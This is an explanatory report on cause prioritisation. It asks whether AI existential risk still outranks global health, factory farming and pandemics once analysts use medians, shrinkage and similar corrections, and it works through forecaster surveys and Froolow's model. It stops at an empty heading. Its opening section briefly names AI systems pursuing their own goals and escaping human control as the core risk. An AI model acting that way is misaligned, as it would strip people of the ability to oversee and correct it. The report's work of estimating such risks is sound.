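# Does AI risk still rank first among causes after standard corrections to the estimates?

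## The claim that AI risk ranks first, and the size of its lead

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems by how much good an extra dollar, or an extra person's work, would do on each. Most of it takes place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, publishes one such ranking, with risks from advanced AI at the top. In its May 2026 strategy statement, it called these risks the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

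AI risks include AI systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build. At worst, these are existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Several common changes in method would lower the estimate for AI relative to those for other causes. Whether AI still ranks first after such a change depends on how large its lead is and which part of the calculation the change affects.

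### How a cause gets its score

The usual method multiplies three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness, or ITN for short. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the names scale and solvability for the first two. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours used to score it by qualitative judgement, then announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* that it would use the percentage that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one extra dollar makes, which is one divided by present spending. Written out:

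> good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The share of the problem solved is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources cancels in the same way between the second and third fractions. This leaves good per dollar, which a donor wants to know but can rarely estimate directly.

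An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a disease costs the world 100 million DALYs a year. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Suppose also that the world spends $2 billion a year on the disease, and that doubling this sum would remove a tenth of the harm. The product is 100 million × 0.1 ÷ 2 billion, or 0.005 DALYs per dollar, and averting one DALY costs $200. (If every further doubling solves the same share, the first extra dollars do about 1.4 times better than this average, a difference too small to matter here.)

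Scores of this kind are usually logarithmic, because the factors differ between causes by multiples of ten or more. Differences are large even within global health. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of a large set of health treatments, in which the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst. A logarithmic scale expresses such differences in small numbers. It also allows the factors to be combined by adding their scores, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the 80,000 Hours version, two points stood for a factor of ten, so a cause that scored six points more than another was a thousand times more promising.

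When the outcome is uncertain, the good in the formula is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people has the same expected value as saving a thousand people for certain. 80,000 Hours relies on this principle but says it does not take such calculations literally.

### The rival causes

Global health has the firmest evidence. About 10 million people a year in poorer countries die of illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage. The charity evaluator GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. By contrast, Britain's National Health Service and many US agencies will pay over $30,000 for an extra year of healthy life, or over $1 million to save a life. Health economists often measure such benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which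 count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less than one.

The case for farmed animal welfare rests on how many animals are affected and how little is spent to help them. The guide estimates that around a trillion animals, most of them fish, die in factory farms every year, while philanthropy aimed at ending factory farming comes to about $400 million a year. One campaign to persuade companies to give up caged eggs cost around $85 million over ten years and has kept about a billion hens out of cages, or roughly twelve hens per dollar. How that compares with saving a child's life depends on the moral weight one gives a hen, which the ITN formula doesn't specify.

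Pandemics are more similar to AI risk. COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, and 80,000 Hours believes that a pathogen engineered to cause mass death could kill more than 90% of humanity. It estimates that spending to guard against worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion a year.

Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 10.8%, close to the 13.7% they gave for a pandemic. A full nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter that starves billions of people, but 80,000 Hours expects more than half of humanity to survive.

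Whether a disaster leaves survivors matters so much to the ranking because of longtermist scale, this report's term for the part of a problem's estimated size that comes from people who may live in the far future. The guide compares a war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with a war that kills everyone. For people now alive, the second is only about 1% worse. But if humanity could otherwise last 100 million years, at one generation a century, the second war also prevents a million future generations. Anyone who counts those generations will give more weight to a small chance of extinction than to a much larger chance of a disaster with survivors.

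### The ranking from 2016 to 2026

80,000 Hours published numerical scores in 2016. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI risk ranked first among ten areas and that health in developing countries ranked last, at more than a thousand times less promising. 80,000 Hours now states that AI and catastrophic pandemics have both been top issues since 2016, but its grouping that year was slightly different. It classed AI risk, promoting effective altruism and research into priorities as "recommended", and put every other area one level lower.

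In April 2025, 80,000 Hours turned its whole strategy toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. As a result, 80,000 Hours stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so only the AI side of the comparison has had new research since then. It warns that its views on the other problems will go out of date.

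Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, made nuclear weapons part of a wider problem called great power conflict, and removed "meta" problems such as research into priorities. The order has been stable since. In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed loss of control of AI first, followed by extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. In late November, Wiblin (2026) urged members of the public who cannot change jobs to press their governments on AI risk (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*).

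The case in the May 2026 strategy statement maps onto the three factors. On importance, 80,000 Hours expects that AI able to do most economically valuable mental work will probably exist by 2040, perhaps much sooner, and that it could lead to extinction or to a loss of human control over the future. On neglectedness, it counts only a few thousand people working on the problem, compared with millions working on conventional social issues. On tractability, it says that the rules and institutions for AI are still taking shape. The case also rests on moral assumptions, above all that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do.

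The 80,000 Hours ranking involves more judgement than the formula suggests. Arden, the organisation's website director, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she started from the previous list, combined surveys of staff and outside advisers with internal discussion, and then made a judgement call. 80,000 Hours had dropped numerical scores by then, partly because rough calculations did not drive its views and partly because the numbers looked more precise than they were. Arden added that the ITN framework still substantially shaped those views. Correcting the arithmetic therefore tests the published argument for the ranking, but the people who make the ranking might not change their views by the same amount.

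### How large the lead is

The clearest breakdown of the lead comes from a forum exchange about the older scores. A reader, OmariZi, said the short verdicts on AI, nuclear security and factory farming looked too similar to justify the order, and that factory farming even seemed more neglected than AI. Ben, answering for 80,000 Hours, said the underlying scores for neglectedness and solvability were similar for AI and factory farming, but the scale of AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI could contribute to existential risk or have other very long-term effects.

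The size of AI risk's lead determines how strong a correction must be to change the ranking. Suppose a recount finds ten times as much spending on AI safety as the ranking assumed. Neglectedness, and therefore the product, falls to a tenth, so a lead of 100 to 1,000 times becomes a lead of 10 to 100 times and AI risk still ranks first. To put factory farming ahead, one correction or several combined must reduce the lead by a factor of 100 to 1,000, or a correction must act on scale, which accounts for nearly all of the lead. Removing the far future from the calculation reduces scale directly.

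The 2026 guide rates work on AI risk as "plausibly another 100 times" more effective than work on the best global health interventions, because AI risk is existential in scale and receives under 1% as much investment. A recount that found more spending on AI safety would shrink this lead by the same factor as the lead over factory farming, so finding ten times as much spending would leave AI about ten times ahead of global health.

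The figure of 100 is also hard to reconcile with another from 80,000 Hours. The guide estimates that the best global health work has about 100 times the impact of work on a typical US social issue, which would put AI 10,000 times ahead of the US issue. But the organisation's ranking page claims a lead of only 100 to 1,000 times for its most pressing problems over familiar causes such as education in rich countries. Combined with the guide's estimate for global health, that would put AI between one and ten times ahead of global health. These comparisons are all loosely defined, and none of them deserves much weight on its own. But AI's lead over global health could be anything from slight to a hundredfold on the organisation's recent numbers, compared with over a thousandfold on its 2016 scores.

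AI has hardly any lead over pandemics. The guide describes loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the top three problems and "nearly tied". The strategy statement's "considerable margin" is compatible with this only because the statement counts AI-enabled biological risks as AI issues. If those risks are counted under pandemics instead, much of the margin disappears, and a correction that lowered the AI estimate by a factor of two or three without changing the pandemic estimate could put pandemics first.

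### Five corrections and three possible results

A correction, in this report, is a change of method that removes a suspected bias or a disputed assumption from a ranking. Five come up most often:

1. Using medians in place of means takes the middle forecast of AI catastrophe as the estimate of the risk, so that a few very high forecasts no longer pull the figure up.
2. Shrinkage moves each estimate toward a prior expectation, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.
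3. Counting company spending adds what AI companies spend on safety to the resources already at work, which makes the cause less neglected (what belongs in that total is itself in dispute).
4. Scoring specific projects replaces the average for the whole cause with an estimate of what a particular piece of work achieves for its cost.
5. Dropping the far future leaves only people alive today, or today's people and the next few generations, in the measure of importance.

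The second has a precedent in the health data above, where errors had inflated the top result, but the leading treatments stayed in the lead after analysts corrected the errors. 80,000 Hours itself lists several assumptions, including the weight given to future generations, and says AI would stand out less to people who reject them.

AI risk still ranks first after a correction if it has the highest estimated value per extra dollar. If it falls behind but stays within a factor of ten of the new leader, the two are practically tied, because estimates of this sort are rarely accurate to within a factor of ten. Someone choosing a career could reasonably ignore a gap of that size, since 80,000 Hours estimates that a job that suits a person better can multiply their impact by as much as 100. A donor who gives everything to the single best option would still switch to the new leader.

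A cause's rank doesn't settle whether it falls below a funding bar, which is a fixed standard of value for money below which a funder declines to pay. The cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities can serve as a demanding bar, and the amount that rich governments will pay to save a life as a lenient one. A cause can be a hundred times less cost-effective than the leading cause and still clear the lenient bar easily.

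### A common yardstick

To compare work on existential risk with these bars, this report measures the risk it removes in basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. With 8 billion people alive, a one basis point risk of extinction amounts to 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths. If $1 billion of work removes that much risk, the cost per present life is $1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250. At other rates, the cost per life is $1,250 divided by the number of basis points removed per billion dollars.

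| Basis points removed per $1 billion | Cost per present life | Compared with $3,000 (global health charities) | Compared with $1 million (rich-country public spending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,250 | 2.4 times better | Clears the bar |
| 0.1 | $12,500 | About 4 times worse, a practical tie | Clears the bar |
| 0.01 | $125,000 | About 42 times worse | Clears the bar |
| 0.001 | $1.25 million | Over 400 times worse | Falls below the bar |

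The break-even point with the $3,000 charities is about 0.42 basis points per billion dollars. All of these figures leave out future people, so they already include the fifth correction.

The 2026 guide equates a 1% reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone with about 80 million lives. That figure is right for a reduction of one percentage point, or 100 basis points, which is easy to confuse with a reduction of 1% of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 5%, a programme that removes 1% of that risk lowers the chance by five basis points and saves 4 million lives in expectation.

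The lives in the table also differ somewhat. GiveWell's $3,000 saves a young child, who has more years ahead than the average person an extinction would kill, so counting DALYs or QALYs would favour global health somewhat more than counting lives does. The conversion of 800,000 deaths per basis point applies only to extinction. A permanent dictatorship built on AI would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but most people might live through it.

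## Surveys and forecasts: what changes when medians replace means

The case for AI risk depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates of that probability range from almost zero to almost 100%. The first of the five corrections replaces the mean of these estimates with the median. "Using the median" can refer to three things.

"Median" can mean the median across forecasters, where many people each give one probability and the middle answer stands for the group. This protects the result from a few careless or extreme answers.

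The median can also mean the median across possible worlds. In this case, one person is unsure how dangerous AI is because controlling advanced AI could be anywhere from easy to very hard, and the risk differs in each case. The median is the risk in the middle case.

Finally, replacing means with medians can mean judging a project by its median outcome. Suppose $1 billion of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, so the median outcome is zero lives saved, but the expected value is 800,000 lives. Nearly all work against rare disasters has a median of zero, including work on pandemics and nuclear war. Simulated safety projects do too, since most have no effect. A $30 gift to a charity that saves a life for $3,000 also has a median of zero, because it has only about a 1% chance of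 saving anyone. But a million such gifts have a median of about 10,000 lives saved, whereas extinction can happen only once, so its outcomes can't average out over many trials. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped therefore has a reason to prefer global health. That preference is about risk and doesn't show that anyone has overestimated the expected value of AI work.

### Which average a ranking needs

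Suppose three worlds are equally likely, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% in the first, 2% in the second and 30% in the third.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value | 2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | Cube root of 0.1 × 2 × 30 | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Same, using odds, then converted back | 2.0% |
| Mean | (0.1 + 2 + 30) ÷ 3 | 10.7% |

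The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 2% chance has odds of 1 to 49. For small probabilities, the geometric mean of the odds is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities. Using odds has the advantage of treating both ends of the scale alike, so 1% and 99% average to 50%.

If this set-up were run 3,000 times, with 1,000 runs in each world, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 + 20 + 300 = 321, or 10.7% of the runs. A contract that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe is therefore worth $10.70. Anyone who sold it for $2, the price based on the median, would lose $8.70 on average. Expected deaths are calculated in the same way as the expected payout, so a ranking by expected value also needs the mean.

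The value of a project also depends on the worlds in which it works. A project that removes a tenth of the risk in all three worlds lowers the overall risk by 1.07 percentage points. If it fails in the most dangerous world, the reduction is only 0.07 points, about 15 times less. If it works only in the most dangerous world, the reduction is 1 point. So a donor who thinks safety work succeeds only in worlds where AI is already fairly safe should value it far less than the mean risk suggests. Switching to the median would be a poor way to account for this, because the problem is low tractability in the most dangerous world.

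It is less clear how to pool different forecasters' opinions. Defenders of the geometric mean of odds cite two large comparisons in which it predicted events better than the ordinary mean or the median. But they still recommend the ordinary mean for combining models with incompatible assumptions, which is arguably the situation with AI. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says one in a million, the ordinary mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.03%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

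### Froolow's model: from 18.7% to 1.6%

The best-known attempt to correct estimates of AI risk in this way is Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran to test its own estimates. The fund had estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone builds AGI, and said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. Froolow concluded that the best estimate was 1.6%.

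Froolow started from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated a chance of about 5% that all six would happen by 2070 (Carlsmith later raised this to about 10%). Froolow adapted the steps to the contest's question, which assumed the invention of AGI and excluded deliberate misuse. He then surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as experts, some only marginally.

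| Step, assuming all earlier steps | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
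| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Same question asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Froolow objected that multiplying the averages hides how much people disagree about each step. He used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers to get one synthetic estimate. He repeated this 5,000 times.

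The resulting estimates are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them is changed to 10%, the product drops below 1%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. About half of the 5,000 estimates were under 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

Froolow tested whether the result depended on his survey. He repeated the simulation with the experts alone, and again with adjusted versions of the estimates by Carlsmith and ten reviewers. In both cases about 35–40% of the draws fell under 3%, fewer than in the main run. Merging some of the steps, so that four remained, made very low estimates rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. He also ran the simulation on Carlsmith's estimates with variations of no more than 1%, and the lopsidedness disappeared, as it should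 when the estimates barely differ.

### Two objections to the model

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a geometric mean across worlds is the wrong average to use for a decision. One described a game in which the player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player doesn't know which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of winning of about 9%, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

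This objection removes most of Froolow's result. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 draws is about 9.6%, six times his headline figure. Drawing the answers separately can't lower this mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The mean is below 18.7% only because Froolow calculated that figure using the geometric mean of odds for each step, which was higher than the ordinary mean for these answers.

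Even 9.6% may be too low, because the draws treat a person's answers to the six questions as unrelated. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control will probably be optimistic about several steps at once. In an example from the comments, Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, so her total is one in a million and his is about 94%. Giving their totals equal weight yields 47%, but mixing their answers step by step makes it look as though the truth must lie between them. When another reader suggested keeping each respondent's six answers together, Froolow reported an ordinary mean of 17.3%, close to the 18.7% he had started from, and a geometric mean of 2.3%.

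Froolow replied that both averages had a plausible defence and that he only weakly preferred the geometric one. He cared about the whole distribution, and argued that a funder should prepare for both a safe world and a dangerous one, and spend more on finding out which is real. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% in an expected-value ranking.

The other objection was that Carlsmith's model describes only one route to catastrophe, a fixed chain in which every step must happen, and that a model with several independent routes would give a higher total risk. Froolow agreed that the model's structure was uncertain and said that testing it would take another essay. He thought a different structure might even lower the risk of the kind of catastrophe the contest covered, for instance by making deliberate misuse more likely to come first. He also narrowed his claim to that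 kind of catastrophe.

Froolow wrote that most AI safety work that was cost-effective before his essay would remain so after it, because the field was young and probably still had cheap opportunities. He did not claim to have shown that AI safety was a poor use of money.

### Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Surveys of real people show a smaller gap between mean and median. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Replacing the mean with the median therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of about three. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least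 a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

These answers date from late 2023, before several generations of more capable AI systems were released. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports more recent estimates from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a conference on existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Using the median lowers the estimate by only about a quarter, because most answers were already high. The high estimates are weaker evidence of the actual risk, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. Some respondents also pointed out that humans could lose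 power permanently without the future being bad.

The same respondents leaned very slightly against putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), but favoured more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). So people who put the total risk at a quarter or more can still think the best-known part of it has enough resources for now.

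### The Persuasion Tournament and its successors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the opposite combination, a low probability and a high priority. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records in short-term forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

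Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for 2100. The figures in the table are superforecasters' unless labeled as AI experts'. "Catastrophe" means that over 10% of humans die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 survive.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
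| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |

All of these figures are medians, and AI still leads on extinction. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at five times the risk from nuclear weapons and 38 times the risk from engineered pathogens. For catastrophes that leave survivors, they put the risk from nuclear weapons at almost twice the risk from AI. AI's first place among these threats therefore depends more on giving extinction special weight than on whether the estimates are averaged by mean or median.

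The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, both groups again gave AI the most, except in the superforecasters' final survey, where nuclear risk ranked first. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The options didn't include global health or farmed animals, so the answers support prioritizing AI only over other existential risks.

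The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants were unsure whether AGI would come this century. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a later test of whether longer discussion would close the gap. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they disagreed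 about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

If a donor trusts the two groups equally, the ordinary mean of their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. But if the donor thinks that one group is basically right and can't tell which, the ordinary mean is the right one to use. Even with 90% of the weight on the sceptics, the ordinary mean is 2.1%, more than fifteen times the sceptics' estimate.

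Past accuracy has not settled which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The most recent expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two thirds if it is rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025)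 criticises an earlier round of the survey for describing even slow progress as something close to AGI by 2030. If that criticism is fair, the risk in a world where AI stalls would be below 2%, though progress since then has made such a world less likely.

An expert median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

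### Whether such probabilities are usable at all

Some critics reject all of these averages, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case. It describes three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a physical model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such model exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which might still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

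The essay then argues that no track record could show skill at forecasting very rare events. Its example is two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet reliably showing that the other was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The essay also suggests that the estimates are probably too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

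The wording of the question can also change the median greatly. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but below one in ten million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

All this is good evidence that the numbers are educated guesses, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. The essay's argument is also narrower than its title may suggest. It objects to governments restricting people's freedom based on such forecasts, but accepts that private decision-makers may find them helpful. Donors who rank causes are private decision-makers, and they can't avoid a comparison by refusing to name a number. If they give to another cause because AI seems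 too speculative, they are already assuming that AI work has a lower expected benefit.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence that it won't. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen. For AI, where ignorance is the main problem, the two numbers can be very far apart. Lohn shows that a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could have the same Belief in it and differ only in how much evidence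 they see against it.

The method describes ignorance well, but it can't rank causes until someone chooses whether to rank by Belief or Plausibility. Belief would favour global health, where the evidence is strong, and Plausibility would favour AI. Lohn grants that different rules for combining experts' views can give different and sometimes strange results. He adds that high ignorance might justify more action on AI, because the Plausibility of a catastrophe could be alarmingly high.

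### The same correction applied to the rival causes

If the median replaces the mean anyway, the estimate of AI risk falls by a factor of 1.4 among safety specialists, about three among AI researchers and about five in the three-world example. Froolow's estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6%, a factor of 12, so a tenfold loss is close to the worst case in this evidence. On the older 80,000 Hours scores, AI leads factory farming by a factor of at least 100, so it would still rank higher after a tenfold cut.

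A fair comparison must also use the median for the other causes. The value of helping hens depends on their moral weight, which is at least as uncertain as AI risk. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a hen's suffering matters 0.1%, 2% or 30% as much as a person's. These are the same three numbers as in the earlier example, so using the median lowers the value of helping hens by the same factor of five, and AI's lead doesn't change.

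More cautious forecasters give lower estimates for both AI and engineered pandemics, and the pandemic estimates fall at least as much proportionally. This matters because 80,000 Hours regards the two risks as nearly tied, so pandemics could overtake AI if only the AI estimate fell. Ord, who is among the more worried experts, put the risk of existential catastrophe over about a century at 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pathogens, making the AI risk three times as high. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction are far lower for both, but the AI estimate is 38 times as high as the pandemic one. The exact change in the ratio means little because the two sets of figures define the disaster differently, but there is no sign in them that lower estimates would favour pandemics.

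Global health gains the most from the switch to medians. The cost of saving a life through its best charities is much less uncertain than the risk from AI, so its mean and median should be close, and nearly all of the reduction falls on the estimate for AI. On recent figures from 80,000 Hours, AI could be anywhere from level with global health to 100 times ahead. After a tenfold cut, the range would run from ten times behind to ten times ahead, which is a practical tie. After the threefold cut that the researcher survey implies, it would run from three times behind to 33 times ahead.

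## Statistical theory: shrinking uncertain estimates toward a prior

Using medians reduces the influence of very high answers, but it ignores how reliable each estimate is. Shrinkage, the second correction, accounts for reliability by moving less certain estimates further toward a prior. A student who comes top in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, because a top mark usually owes something to luck. The drop tends to be larger if the exam was a poor test of ability. Similarly, a very high estimate of a cause's value per dollar is probably partly due to error. Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimate for AI risk more than the estimates for global health, which are much more certain.

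### The formula

The scores here are logarithms to base 10, so a score of 1 means ten times as much good per dollar as some reference point, and a score of 3 means a thousand times as much. Before seeing any estimate, a donor expects a cause's true score θ to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the prior, and τ is its spread. An analyst then produces an estimate y, which equals θ plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible θ is now proportional to

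> exp[−(θ − m)² ÷ 2τ²] × exp[−(y − θ)² ÷ 2σ²]

The product is another bell curve, which peaks where (θ − m) ÷ τ² = (y − θ) ÷ σ². Solving for θ gives the updated score:

> updated score = w × y + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The weight on the estimate, w, is the prior variance (τ²) divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance (σ²). If the error's standard deviation equals the prior's, the estimate gets half the weight. If it is twice the prior's, the estimate gets a fifth. The variance that remains after the update is τ²σ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

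The updated score is the base-10 logarithm of the median value per dollar. The mean value per dollar is higher, because a result ten times better than the median adds more value than a result ten times worse removes. The base-10 logarithm of the mean is the updated score plus 1.15 (half the natural logarithm of 10) times the remaining variance.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, on a log10 scale, the estimate for AI is 3 with an error of 2, and the estimate for global health is 1 with an error of 0.3. The prior for both has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. All of these inputs are invented. Before shrinkage, AI leads by a factor of 100, which is the top of the range in recent 80,000 Hours figures. An error of 2 means that the AI estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

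| | AI | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 1 |
| Weight on the estimate | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.09) = 0.917 |
| Updated median, as a logarithm | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Remaining variance | 0.80 | 0.083 |
| Updated mean, as a logarithm | 0.60 + 1.15 × 0.80 = 1.52 | 0.917 + 1.15 × 0.083 = 1.01 |

In ordinary units, the median is about 4 for AI and 8 for global health. AI still ranks first by mean, at about 33 to 10, though its lead has fallen from a factor of 100 to about three. AI work is more cost-effective in only about 37% of cases, but it is sometimes better by a very large factor, and the best 2% of possibilities account for half of its mean.

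The result also depends on the prior's spread, which says how much causes really differ.

| Prior spread | AI median | Global health median | AI mean | Global health mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.81 | Global health on both |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 1.01 | AI on the mean only |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 2.74 | 1.06 | AI on both |

Global health ranks higher than AI by both mean and median if the spread is below about 0.76, and AI ranks higher by both if the spread is above about 1.37. Between those values, the ranking depends on whether the mean or the median is used, and a ranking by expected value uses the mean.

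AI's lead on the mean depends heavily on the shape of the prior. With a spread of 1, a cause that nobody had ever studied would have a mean of about 14 units, compared with 10 for global health. AI would therefore lead even without the evidence that raises its mean to 33. Someone who finds that absurd may think the prior makes extreme successes too likely. If no cause could do more than 100 units of good per dollar, AI's mean would drop to about 16, and with a ceiling of 30 units, AI and global health would be about level.

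### The optimizer's curse

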